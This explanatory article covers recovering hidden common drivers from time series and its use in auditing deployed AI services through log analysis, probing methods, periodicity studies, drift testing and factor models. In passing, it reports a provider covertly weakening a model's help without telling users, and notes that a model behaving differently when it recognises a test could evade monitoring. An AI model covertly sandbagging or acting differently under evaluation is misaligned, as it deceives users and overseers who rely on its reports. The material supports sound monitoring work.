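# Recovering a hidden common driver from time series, and its use in finding unobserved inputs to deployed AI systems

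## The problem: many series, one unseen cause

A hidden common driver is an unrecorded quantity that varies over time and influences several quantities that people did record. Economists look for one when output, employment and prices rise and fall together, and biologists look for one when genes switch on together. Doz and Fuleky, writing on the economists' methods, note that early applications suggested a few hidden factors were behind much of the movement in the major economic aggregates.

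Deployed AI systems pose the same kind of problem. A deployed language model's behaviour depends on instructions, settings and infrastructure that its users never see, and when one of these changes, many measurable features of that behaviour can shift at once. Econometrics, control theory, neuroscience and physics all have methods for inferring a hidden driver from recorded time series. An analyst who has only an AI system's logs can try these methods.

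### A panel from a coding assistant

Claude Code is a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic: a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands on a programmer's machine. Each such action is a tool call, and the program logs every session. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, had Claude itself analyse 6,852 of these session files, with 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April 2026. Three of the quantities moved like this:

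| Log series | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per file edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Median length of reasoning, in characters (estimated) | about 2,200 (to 8 Feb) | about 720 (late Feb) | about 600 (from 12 Mar) |

"Reasoning" here means the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. The later logs no longer contain that text, so its length is an estimate based on the size of the signature field still stored for each block of reasoning. In 7,146 cases where both were available, signature size and text length had a correlation of 0.971.

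A time series is one quantity measured at successive times. A log series is a time series that an analyst computes from an AI system's logs at regular intervals, such as reads per edit in each week. A panel is a set of N series that cover the same T time points. The table is not yet a panel, because only reads per edit is given by week (6.3 in the week of 2 February, 2.8 two weeks later, 1.6 by the week of 30 March). The other two quantities are averages over periods whose boundaries do not match. Anyone with the raw session files could recompute all three by week, which would give a panel with N = 3 and T = 10. That is tiny compared with the panels economists use, which often have more than a hundred series covering decades.

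A latent variable appears in a model of the data but is not measured directly. A hidden common driver is a latent variable that changes over time and affects several of the series. Gilpin (2024), in *Recurrences reveal shared causal drivers of complex time series*, adds the condition that the driver affects these series but they cannot affect it. For an AI service, this condition holds better over days than over months. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026 and restored it on 7 April because users had complained, so the assistant's behaviour eventually affected the setting.

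### Inputs that a user may not see

A deployed model receives much more text than the user types. The company running the product writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before the conversation. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. It removed the line four days later, after broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The product can also add text during a conversation, including passages from a search tool, reminders, and notes saved from earlier sessions. Text can also go missing. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug in Claude Code discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour.

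The hidden input can also be a setting. Besides reasoning effort, settings include the temperature, which governs how often the model picks less likely words, and penalties for repetition. Providers usually leave such choices undocumented, according to *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of how to audit AI services from outside. Users can also miss a change that is announced. Anthropic showed users a dialog about the new effort level, but at least one wrote afterwards that he had learned of it only when output quality collapsed.

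The model itself can change while its name stays the same. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) describes an announced plan by the Chinese developer DeepSeek to answer every request for its V4 Pro model with the smaller V4.1 Flash from 14 September 2026. Customers' code, including the model name, would stay the same. Routing, the rule that decides which model or server handles each request, can also change the model for only some requests. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Claude Fable 5 model and visibly passes some requests, such as those for help with offensive hacking, to its Opus models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports a routing error that affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour.

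The serving layer below the model includes chips, compilers and numerical precision. Anthropic serves Claude on three different hardware platforms, and a compiler fault on one of them affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks in 2025. A provider can also save money by storing each of a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to detect this substitution from outside. Server load is another suspected cause. benvanik took differences between hours of the day as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when demand was high, though Anthropic had stated in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or load.

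A provider may also hide an input on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the accompanying safety document that the model would give weakened help with frontier AI development without telling the user. The methods it listed, which Willison (2026) reproduces, were altered prompts, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs) and light retraining of a small part of the model's weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It reversed the policy within days. Willison quotes its explanation for hiding the limits, which was that visible safeguards take longer to build well because users can probe them. Some hidden inputs are therefore designed to resist inference.

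### Three reasons for series to move together

Suppose the three log series, recomputed by week, do shift together. A common driver would explain this. In that case, some setting changed, and the model reasoned less, read less and annoyed its user more, each as a direct result of that change.

The series could instead be influencing one another. A model that reasons briefly may plan less reading. A model that edits files it has not read makes mistakes, and the user sees them and presses Escape. On this account, a change in reasoning length alone is enough to change the other two series, and benvanik argues for roughly this chain. The two accounts could also both be true, with a hidden setting shortening the reasoning and the shorter reasoning leading to less reading and more interruptions.

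The remaining possibility is that the series correlate only because they have trends that coincide. From the week of 2 February to the week of 30 March, reads per edit correlate at −0.88 with the week number. Anything else that rose steadily that spring, such as the hours of daylight in Berlin, would correlate with reads per edit about as strongly.

A common driver need not come from the provider. In February benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. By early March that had become five to ten or more, across ten projects. A change that large in what the user asks for could plausibly alter how much reading an edit needs and how often a person steps in, even if nothing changed at Anthropic.

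A high correlation is not enough to tell these explanations apart. If one series influences another, the second should lag the first, but weekly data will not show the lag if the whole chain of influence takes only an afternoon. Coincident trends tend to lose their correlation when the analyst compares week-to-week changes instead of levels. The effects of a driver on the provider's side should also appear in the logs of other users who have different projects and no influence on one another.

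### Whether, when and what

An investigator can ask three questions, each much harder than the one before: whether a hidden driver exists, how it changed over time, and what it was.

Showing that the series share more movement than separate causes and chance would produce is enough to establish that a driver exists, but there may be more than one. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints of spring 2026 to a lowered effort setting, a bug in idle sessions and an added line in the system prompt. Each affected a different slice of traffic over a different period, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

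Recovering the path means estimating the driver's value at every time point. Gilpin observes that many existing methods give only the average strength and direction of influence among known variables, and he calls recovering influences over time an open problem. Noise destroys part of the information each series carries about the driver, and some series respond to it only weakly. The recovered path usually has no natural units, and often its sign is undetermined, because the same panel fits either a driver that rose and suppressed reading or one that fell and had been encouraging it.

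To identify the driver, the investigator needs information from outside the panel, such as a dated list of candidates. Anthropic's three changes would have left differently shaped paths. The effort setting stepped down on 4 March and up on 7 April. The bug ran from 26 March to 10 April and affected only sessions that had gone idle. The prompt line lasted four days, so it would affect at most one or two points in a weekly series. A precise enough estimate of the path could rule out some of these changes, but it could not separate two that began on the same day and had similar effects.

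### Linearity, stationarity, identifiability

Linearity is the assumption that responses are proportional to the driver and that separate influences add up. For example, if 100 fewer words of reasoning lead to one fewer file read, 200 fewer words lead to two fewer. There is already reason to doubt this for language models. bcherny, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, looked into one user's complaint and found that the model had made up facts on turns where it emitted no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. That looks more like a threshold than a proportional response. It is also doubtful that influences add up, since Anthropic says the line it added to the system prompt did its damage in combination with other prompt changes.

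Stationarity is the assumption that means, variances and correlations over time do not change during the sample. Daily rolls of one die are stationary, unlike the daily sales of a growing shop. benvanik's logs are much more like the shop's sales, with requests to the model rising from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. This was partly because there were more sessions and partly, benvanik thinks, because of retries after bad output. A lasting change to a hidden setting shifts the mean of every series it affects, so the event an investigator is looking for can violate the method's stationarity assumption.

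A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would single out one answer for it. The width of a rectangle is not identifiable from its area, however precisely the area is measured. More data reduces the effect of noise but does not solve this problem. Gilpin gives the case of a series that responds to some function of a driver's past values. From observation alone, we cannot tell whether "the driver" is the original quantity, a delayed copy of it or a transformed one, and if there are several drivers, we cannot distinguish them from mixtures of themselves. An intervention, which deliberately changes one input while the rest stays fixed, can help. For example, a Claude Code user who suspects that the default effort setting is the cause can set effort back to high and watch whether reads per edit recover.

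### Who can see what

The user of a coding assistant has session logs. Willison (2025) found 379 megabytes of them on his own machine, and that Claude Code deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes a setting. Logs from before a change may therefore be gone by the time anyone wants to make a comparison, and benvanik lost most of January's logs this way. SyFI TraceLab, a tool for examining such logs, extracts the model name at each step, the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the tools it called and the timing. The record of the model's reasoning is weaker because, as McCanna points out, the user can read only a summary of the reasoning that drove its actions. The logs also omit the provider's routing decisions and the state of its servers, and the user's own habits affect every series.

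An outside auditor can avoid that last difficulty with probes, which are fixed requests sent repeatedly to the same endpoint (one address at which a provider serves one model). If the requests never change, a change in the answers must come from the provider's side or from the randomness of the model's sampling. But probes give the auditor a narrow view. In the setting that *API-TAIL* studies, the auditor sees only the returned text and cannot even assume that the service uses the requested temperature. Providers can also serve the same model in many legitimate ways, so unusual answers are weak evidence of a swapped model until the auditor has accounted for all the ordinary settings that might produce them.

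The provider can answer many questions from its configuration records, without inference. When a user sent in reports of bad sessions, bcherny checked the telemetry, saw that every request had gone out at high effort, and could rule out the lowered effort default as the cause. Statistical analysis of the user's logs would have been slower and less certain.

Looking up an input requires knowing which one to look up. Anthropic began investigating the problems in early March 2026, and at first neither its internal use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced them. It took more than a week to find and confirm the bug in idle sessions, partly because two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The company says it could identify and fix the faults because users had sent feedback and posted specific, reproducible examples.

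## Hidden changes already measured in AI services

Several groups have probed AI services for hidden changes since 2025, usually testing each endpoint separately. They have found dozens of changes but have had trouble telling small ones from noise, because a language model often gives different answers to the same request.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these logarithms to monitor services cheaply. (An API is the channel through which other programs send requests to a model.) The researchers send the single letter "x" and ask for only one token in reply.

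The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so checking whether two replies match exactly would raise constant false alarms. The method compares averages instead:

1. Send the probe N times in each of two periods. Each reply lists the log probabilities of the likeliest 5 to 20 tokens, depending on the provider.
2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
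3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
5. Pool the 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, and recalculate S. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the real one.

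Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.45, −1.30 and −3.15 in the second. Then S = (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15)/3 = 0.10. If only 2 in 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.10 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, which anyone can download. They altered the models by retraining them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that its test statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5.

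| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares the text of answers | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is the lower price. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a light form of retraining that changes only a small set of added weights. Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 included light retraining, but they applied only to certain kinds of request, so the letter "x" would probably not have triggered them.

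### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the probe every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints at ten providers. An ordinary significance test would have been useless, because hourly testing at the 5% level produces more than 400 false alarms per endpoint per year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem as controlling false alarms while still detecting changes quickly. (An analyst can monitor the forecast errors of a Kalman filter, described later, in the same way.) Chauvin and colleagues used a very strict rule. They compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the next 24, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

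The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, where a user might expect the most stability. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered the rule. The changes remain "suspected" because no provider confirmed any of them. When the researchers asked about some earlier cases, two providers did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

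Two of the 37 changes appeared in both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, as a shared cause would produce. At the average rate, an unrelated endpoint would have about a 0.5% chance of changing within a day of any given date. A shared cause is unsurprising here, since both endpoints are supposed to serve the same model, but these pairs are the closest thing in the data to a common driver.

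The method needs providers to return log probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, did so. Providers can also block such short requests, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when users reached them through OpenRouter.

### Detecting changes from the text alone

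*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that detects changes without log probabilities. It sets the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token. Most prompts then give the same answer every time, even after a small change to the model. But if two tokens are tied for most likely, the answer varies between them, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test falls to zero for an ordinary prompt. It also proves that for a tied prompt, the ratio grows without limit for almost any change to the weights.

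In theory, exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and serving noise make them common. The researchers sent random one-token prompts to 131 endpoints, three times each, and kept the prompts that gave more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on about three quarters of the endpoints. For monitoring, they collect 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts, and later three new answers to each.

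One prompt is not enough to distinguish a broken tie from chance. With two tied tokens, three answers will all match by chance a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), which looks the same as a broken tie. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

On a wider set of altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At that price, the next-best text-only method reached 0.61. Log-probability tracking is still cheaper and slightly more accurate where a provider allows it.

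In live use, B3IT found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is well above the earlier rate, but the endpoints and the rule for reporting a change were both different. This time there was some confirmation, because Together AI's public changelog shows that on 29 January 2026 the provider redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

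Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a more expensive method, Stability Monitor, in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. It sends 800 short requests, converts the answers into vectors, and compares the whole set with an earlier one. It adds up evidence over successive comparisons, using statistics designed for repeated testing. In trials on their own server, it detected a change of model, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

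In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The previous month, almost every check of another provider, DeepInfra, had detected a change, while checks of the endpoint run by the model's own developer detected none. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what would count as a change in an endpoint that varies as much as DeepInfra's.

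### Changes that a probe does not reach

A probe can detect only changes that apply to its own requests. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of the Grok chatbot on the social network X three times. Chauvin and colleagues recount that two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Requests sent through the API of Grok's developer, xAI, need not carry the system prompt used on X, so an auditor probing the API could have missed all three changes.

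In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chat product. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. They tried to reproduce the chat products' behaviour by adding publicly circulated system prompts and varying the sampling and reasoning settings, which sometimes shifted the scores but did not reliably close the gap. They could not be sure that both routes led to exactly the same model, so a difference in models may explain some of the gap.

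### A daily and weekly rhythm in GPT-4o

*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) looked for regular rises and falls in performance rather than lasting changes. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, Tschisgale and Wulff asked one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours. The question was about how long two batteries can power two bulbs in different circuits. They scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The mean score was 0.632, with no significant trend.

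Tschisgale and Wulff then applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves of different periods and measures how much each contributes to the variance. Six periods passed their significance threshold: 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. By their calculation, these waves account for 20.3% of the variance in the series of ten-answer averages. Together, the waves move the score by 0.139 between the highest and lowest points of their sum. They interpret this as a daily rhythm whose shape changes over the week.

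Any such rhythm is small compared with the noise. Single answers have a standard deviation of 0.260, so an average of ten has a standard error of 0.260/√10 = 0.082. Each wave has an amplitude of about 0.015, less than a fifth of that, so it would be invisible at any one time point. Fitting a wave to all 693 time points reduces the standard error of its amplitude to 0.082 × √(2/693) = 0.0044, which is small enough to detect a wave of this size, if there is one.

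That is doubtful, because the 5% threshold applies separately to each of 88 frequencies. About four should pass by chance, and only six did.

The variance is a bigger problem, because it is close to what a model with no rhythm would produce. The powers of the six waves sum to 0.00139, and if that is 20.3% of the total, the averages have a variance of about 0.0069. Averages of ten independent answers from an unchanging model would have a variance of 0.260²/10 = 0.0068. If a fifth of the variance were periodic, it would add to this sampling noise and bring the total to about 0.0080, roughly three standard errors above the observed figure.

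The measured periods do not fit the theory well either. A daily rhythm that varies over the week should produce peaks at 21.0 and 28.0 hours. The first appears, but the second is at 30.9 hours, which Tschisgale and Wulff attribute to the limited resolution of their analysis. Their formula also gives peaks at 11.2 and 12.9 hours for a twice-daily component, not near 9.2 and 10.6 as they write, so the 9.6-hour peak remains unexplained.

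The threshold comes from shuffling the time points, which removes any correlation between neighbouring values. Slow, irregular drift could exceed this threshold at long periods, so even a result clearly above it would not establish a regular cycle. With only one question and one model tested, a real cycle might not appear with other questions or models. Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge the narrow scope and high sampling noise, and recommend hourly measurements with more answers each time.

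### Server load

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that server load could cause the rhythm. Demand for chatbots peaks during working hours, and a provider could respond by shortening prompts or sending requests to a compressed copy of the model. They cannot test this with their data, so they propose repeating the experiment on a locally hosted model, where a rhythm caused by shared load should disappear.

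In 2025, Anthropic denied that it lowers quality in response to high demand (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is evidence against deliberate rationing at Anthropic, but it is not evidence of what OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Load can also change a model's output unintentionally. A server processes many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on demand. Computers round numbers as they add them, and common routines add them in a different order for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities on a busy server, and where two tokens are nearly tied, the text can change too. Chauvin and colleagues credit this explanation to Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, as do Leshin and colleagues. Successive requests may also go to different chips, which adds variation. But rounding differences have no obvious tendency to make answers worse, so they explain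 scatter better than they explain a regular cycle in average quality.

One small experiment suggests that load affects speed more than quality. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports tests of GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but average performance stayed roughly the same.

Log-probability tracking of the same version of GPT-4o from June to December 2025 detected no change. A daily rhythm could still have been present, because each comparison was between two full days and would have averaged it out.

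*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) proposes response time as a sign of model switching, since different models run at different speeds. If a gateway sometimes substitutes another model, repeated requests may fall into a fast group and a slow group. Load also affects response times, so the researchers send the repeated requests within a short period.

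### Daily benchmark scores

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models' answers are right, which is what a user would notice. It tests a range of commercial models, in most cases daily, on about 105 everyday tasks, including decoding ciphers, identifying birds and reading transit maps. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, every model's score changed from day to day, sometimes enough to alter the rankings, but none showed a steady trend.

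The paper interprets the day-to-day changes in scores as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release. Noise is at least as good an explanation, because each model gets only one attempt at each task per day. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, and they took only the 35 text tasks because they cannot process images. If a model had an 85% chance of passing each of 35 tasks, its daily score would have a standard error of 6 percentage points. The true standard error is probably lower, since a model will get some tasks right or wrong every time. Running the benchmark several times on one day would show how much of the fluctuation is noise.

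In one trial, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol peaked at almost 75% on 26 July and fell the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model since release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest a connection between the fall and the changes. However, scores often fall after an unusually high reading even when nothing has changed, and OpenAI presented its changes as improvements.

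### Drift in a model's dispositions

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, provides the kind of error analysis that GardenBench lacks. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down. Kaplan tests two dispositions with 30 questions each, in six wordings, and has a second model label every answer as aligned or not. He ran his experiments on two small open-weight models that he retrained himself, so that he knew what had changed, and has not tried the method on a commercial service.

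To measure how much the results move when nothing has changed, each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of the 40 configurations, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the randomness of the tested models, and only 2–16% came from the labelling. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better labelling model.

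Kaplan uses the noise to calculate the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points in the most consistent model and 6.5 to 11 points in the others. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions.

Kaplan retrained one model on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its self-interest score was only 1 point lower than after training on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the score was 30 points lower. A monitor that tested the model only in its default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed this change.

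Averaging can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, a self-interest score fell by about 18 points, but the overall score, which combined it with six other dispositions, changed by no more than the noise. An analyst who combines many log series into one index could miss a change in the same way.

Kaplan also found that the same unmodified model scored up to 3 points differently on different server instances. That is about the smallest drift his test can detect, so on a commercial service, a routing change could look like a change in disposition. The questions are also recognisable as tests, so the method could miss changes in a model that behaves differently when tested.

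### From single endpoints to a panel

These methods can detect a change at one endpoint or in one score, but if ten endpoints change, they cannot show whether there were ten causes or one. So far, the evidence for shared causes consists of coincidences that the researchers noticed afterwards. Besides the free and paid pairs, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found changes in the same DeepSeek model at two providers, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI's changelog shows that the company redirected requests for this model to a newer version on 23 January 2026, and the researchers suggest that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have done something similar.

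Some measures remove the effect of a common driver. Leshin and colleagues score each provider by how far its answers are from those of all the other providers of the same model, divided by the median distance. They point out that this score detects individual outliers, not uniform shifts. If every provider changed in the same way on the same day, the score would barely change.

Testing each series separately also wastes evidence. Suppose 25 endpoints each shift by one standard error in the same direction. No single test would flag any of them, but if their noise is independent, the average shift is five times its own standard error.

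Factor analysis estimates a small number of unobserved factors that would account for the correlations among many measurements. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses it to find the skills underlying many models' scores on many tasks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) does something similar after adjusting for each model's release date. Both compare different models and do not follow the same services over time.

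No one appears to have published a factor analysis of a panel of monitored AI services. The hourly log probabilities that Chauvin and colleagues collected would be an obvious place to start. They cover 189 endpoints for an average of 83 days each, although the dates are not the same for every endpoint.

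## Extracting a common factor from a panel

The factor model is the simplest description of a panel with a hidden common driver. Every series responds to the same unobserved quantity and has some noise of its own:

x_it = λ_i f_t + e_it

Here x_it is the value of series i at time t, minus that series' average. The factor f_t is the driver's value at time t, the loading λ_i is how strongly series i responds to the driver, and e_it is the noise specific to series i. For a coding assistant, f_t might be the effort setting on day t. Reads per edit would then have a positive loading, and user interruptions a negative one.

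### The pattern in the covariances

The covariance of two series is the average product of their deviations from their means. Suppose that the factor has a variance of 1, and that each series' own noise is uncorrelated with the factor and with the noise of every other series. The covariance of series i and j is then λ_i λ_j, because the factor is all they have in common. Four series with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.4 have these covariances:

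| | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 | Series 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | – | 0.48 | −0.40 | 0.32 |
| Series 2 | 0.48 | – | −0.30 | 0.24 |
| Series 3 | −0.40 | −0.30 | – | −0.20 |
| Series 4 | 0.32 | 0.24 | −0.20 | – |

Away from the diagonal, every row is a multiple of every other row. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another has rank one. With r drivers, the pattern has rank r, and it is called "low-rank" when r is much smaller than the number of series.

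An analyst can test for this pattern. If there is one factor, the covariance of series 1 and 2 times the covariance of series 3 and 4 equals the corresponding product for either of the other two pairings, and here all three products are −0.096. Three series are too few for this test, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three covariances with the right signs. The three log series from the coding assistant would therefore fit a one-factor model whether or not a common driver existed.

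### Estimation by principal components

The usual way to estimate the factor is by principal components:

1. Subtract each series' mean and divide by its standard deviation. Otherwise a series measured in thousands of characters would outweigh one measured in reads per edit.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of series, which gives an N × N matrix.
3. Find the weights, with squares that sum to 1, that give the weighted sum of the series the largest possible variance. These weights are the matrix's leading eigenvector, and the variance is its largest eigenvalue.
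4. Calculate the weighted sum at each time point and rescale it to a variance of 1. This is the estimated factor.
5. Regress each series on the estimated factor to get its loading.
6. For another factor, repeat from step 3, using only weights that make the new sum uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

*Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models* (Bai and Ng, 2002) uses the fact that the estimated loadings and factor paths minimize the sum of squared residuals.

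The method works because averaging over many series cancels their own noise. If the analyst already knew the loadings, and every series had a noise variance of 1, a good estimate of the factor would be

Σλ_i x_it / Σλ_i² = f_t + Σλ_i e_it / Σλ_i²

The error has a variance of 1/Σλ_i². For 50 series with loadings of 0.2, that is 1/(50 × 0.04) = 0.5, half the variance of the factor itself. Collecting more days of data would not reduce it. Barigozzi and Luciani (2020), in *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Inference of Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*, list the general rates. When both dimensions are large, the error in the factor typically shrinks like 1/√N and the error in the loadings like 1/√T. (The estimator they study works together with the Kalman filter, described later.)

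Every panel, even one of pure noise, has a first principal component, so finding one with a plausible-looking path is not evidence of a common driver.

### Drivers that act with a delay

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis in 1904 to explain why people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. Economists adapted it to time series in the late 1970s (Barigozzi and Hallin, 2023, *Dynamic Factor Models*). Their standard model at the time forecast each series from the previous values of all the series. For 100 series, that model has 15,050 parameters, while a one-factor model has 200, a loading and a noise variance for each series.

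In 1977 Geweke, followed by Sargent and Sims, let each series respond to past values of the factor as well as the present one:

x_it = λ_i0 f_t + λ_i1 f_(t−1) + λ_i2 f_(t−2) + … + e_it

This is the dynamic version of the model. For example, a lower effort setting might shorten reasoning immediately but lead to extra bug fixes only the next day.

Such delays can mislead an analyst who looks only at same-day correlations. If the driver's value on one day is unrelated to its value on the next, a series that responds at once and a series that responds a day later have a same-day covariance of zero. When half the panel responds at once and the other half responds a day later, principal component analysis will produce two factors even though there is only one driver. More generally, Barigozzi and Hallin explain that q drivers with effects that last up to s further periods can appear as q(s + 1)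 factors. A setting that stays the same for weeks causes less trouble, because its value today is nearly always the same as its value yesterday.

Geweke's model assumes that the noise in each series is uncorrelated with the noise in the others, which is unlikely in a large panel. In 1983 Chamberlain and Rothschild allowed weak correlations. Under this weaker assumption, the factor cannot be separated from the noise with a fixed number of series, however long they are, but separation becomes possible as the number of series grows.

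Two approaches followed in the early 2000s. Stock and Watson still related each series to the factor's value on the same day, and used ordinary principal components. Forni, Hallin, Lippi and Reichlin allowed both delayed responses and correlated noise, and computed principal components separately for fast and slow movements. Their original method uses future as well as past values, so it performs poorly at the ends of the sample. That would be a serious drawback for monitoring a live service, but later versions need only past values.

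### Choosing the number of factors

Adding a factor always improves the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when the improvement is large enough. Bai and Ng propose several similar criteria. One is to choose the number k that minimises

ln V(k) + k × (N + T)/(NT) × ln(min(N, T))

where V(k) is the average squared residual with k factors. The second term is a penalty for each extra factor. It depends on both N and T because the analyst has to estimate the factor's path as well as the loadings.

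In simulations with one true factor, 100 series (N) and 40 time points (T), this criterion chose one factor every time. Some older criteria, with penalties based on N or T alone, chose eight, the maximum allowed. But with only 10 series, this criterion also chose eight. Bai and Ng found it precise when N and T were both at least 40. The coding assistant's panel is much smaller, with three series and ten weeks.

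Their theory allows each series' own noise to be correlated over time, to vary in size, and to depend weakly on the factor, for instance by being larger on days when the factor is far from its average. The noise can also be correlated across series, as long as the correlations of a typical series with all the others have a sum that stays bounded as the panel grows. In one simulation, each series' noise included a fifth of the random shocks of up to ten neighbours on each side, and the criteria still performed well.

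Log series can easily violate this condition when they share a denominator. Reads per edit, searches per edit and commands per edit all rise on a day with unusually few edits. Suppose ten of 50 series share a denominator and their noise has pairwise correlations of 0.3. This alone produces an eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. A real driver with a loading of 0.2 on all 50 series produces an eigenvalue of only 1 + 50 × 0.04 = 3, so principal components would rank the denominator above the driver. Keeping one series per denominator would avoid the problem.

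Other rules look for a gap in the list of eigenvalues. *Determining the number of factors from empirical distribution of eigenvalues* (Onatski, 2010) shows that the largest eigenvalues due to noise cluster around a single point, while those due to factors keep growing with the panel. Onatski's estimator works well even when the series' own noise is substantially correlated. A simpler rule cuts the list where the ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues is largest. According to *Structural Change Detection in High-Dimensional Transformed Factor Models via Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026), this rule can badly undercount the factors when a dominant one masks weaker ones. In AI logs, how much a customer uses the service could be such a dominant factor.

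### Sign, scale and rotation

The data cannot determine the factor's sign or units. Reversing the signs of both the factor and its loadings, or doubling the factor and halving the loadings, gives exactly the same data. By convention, the factor is scaled to have a variance of 1.

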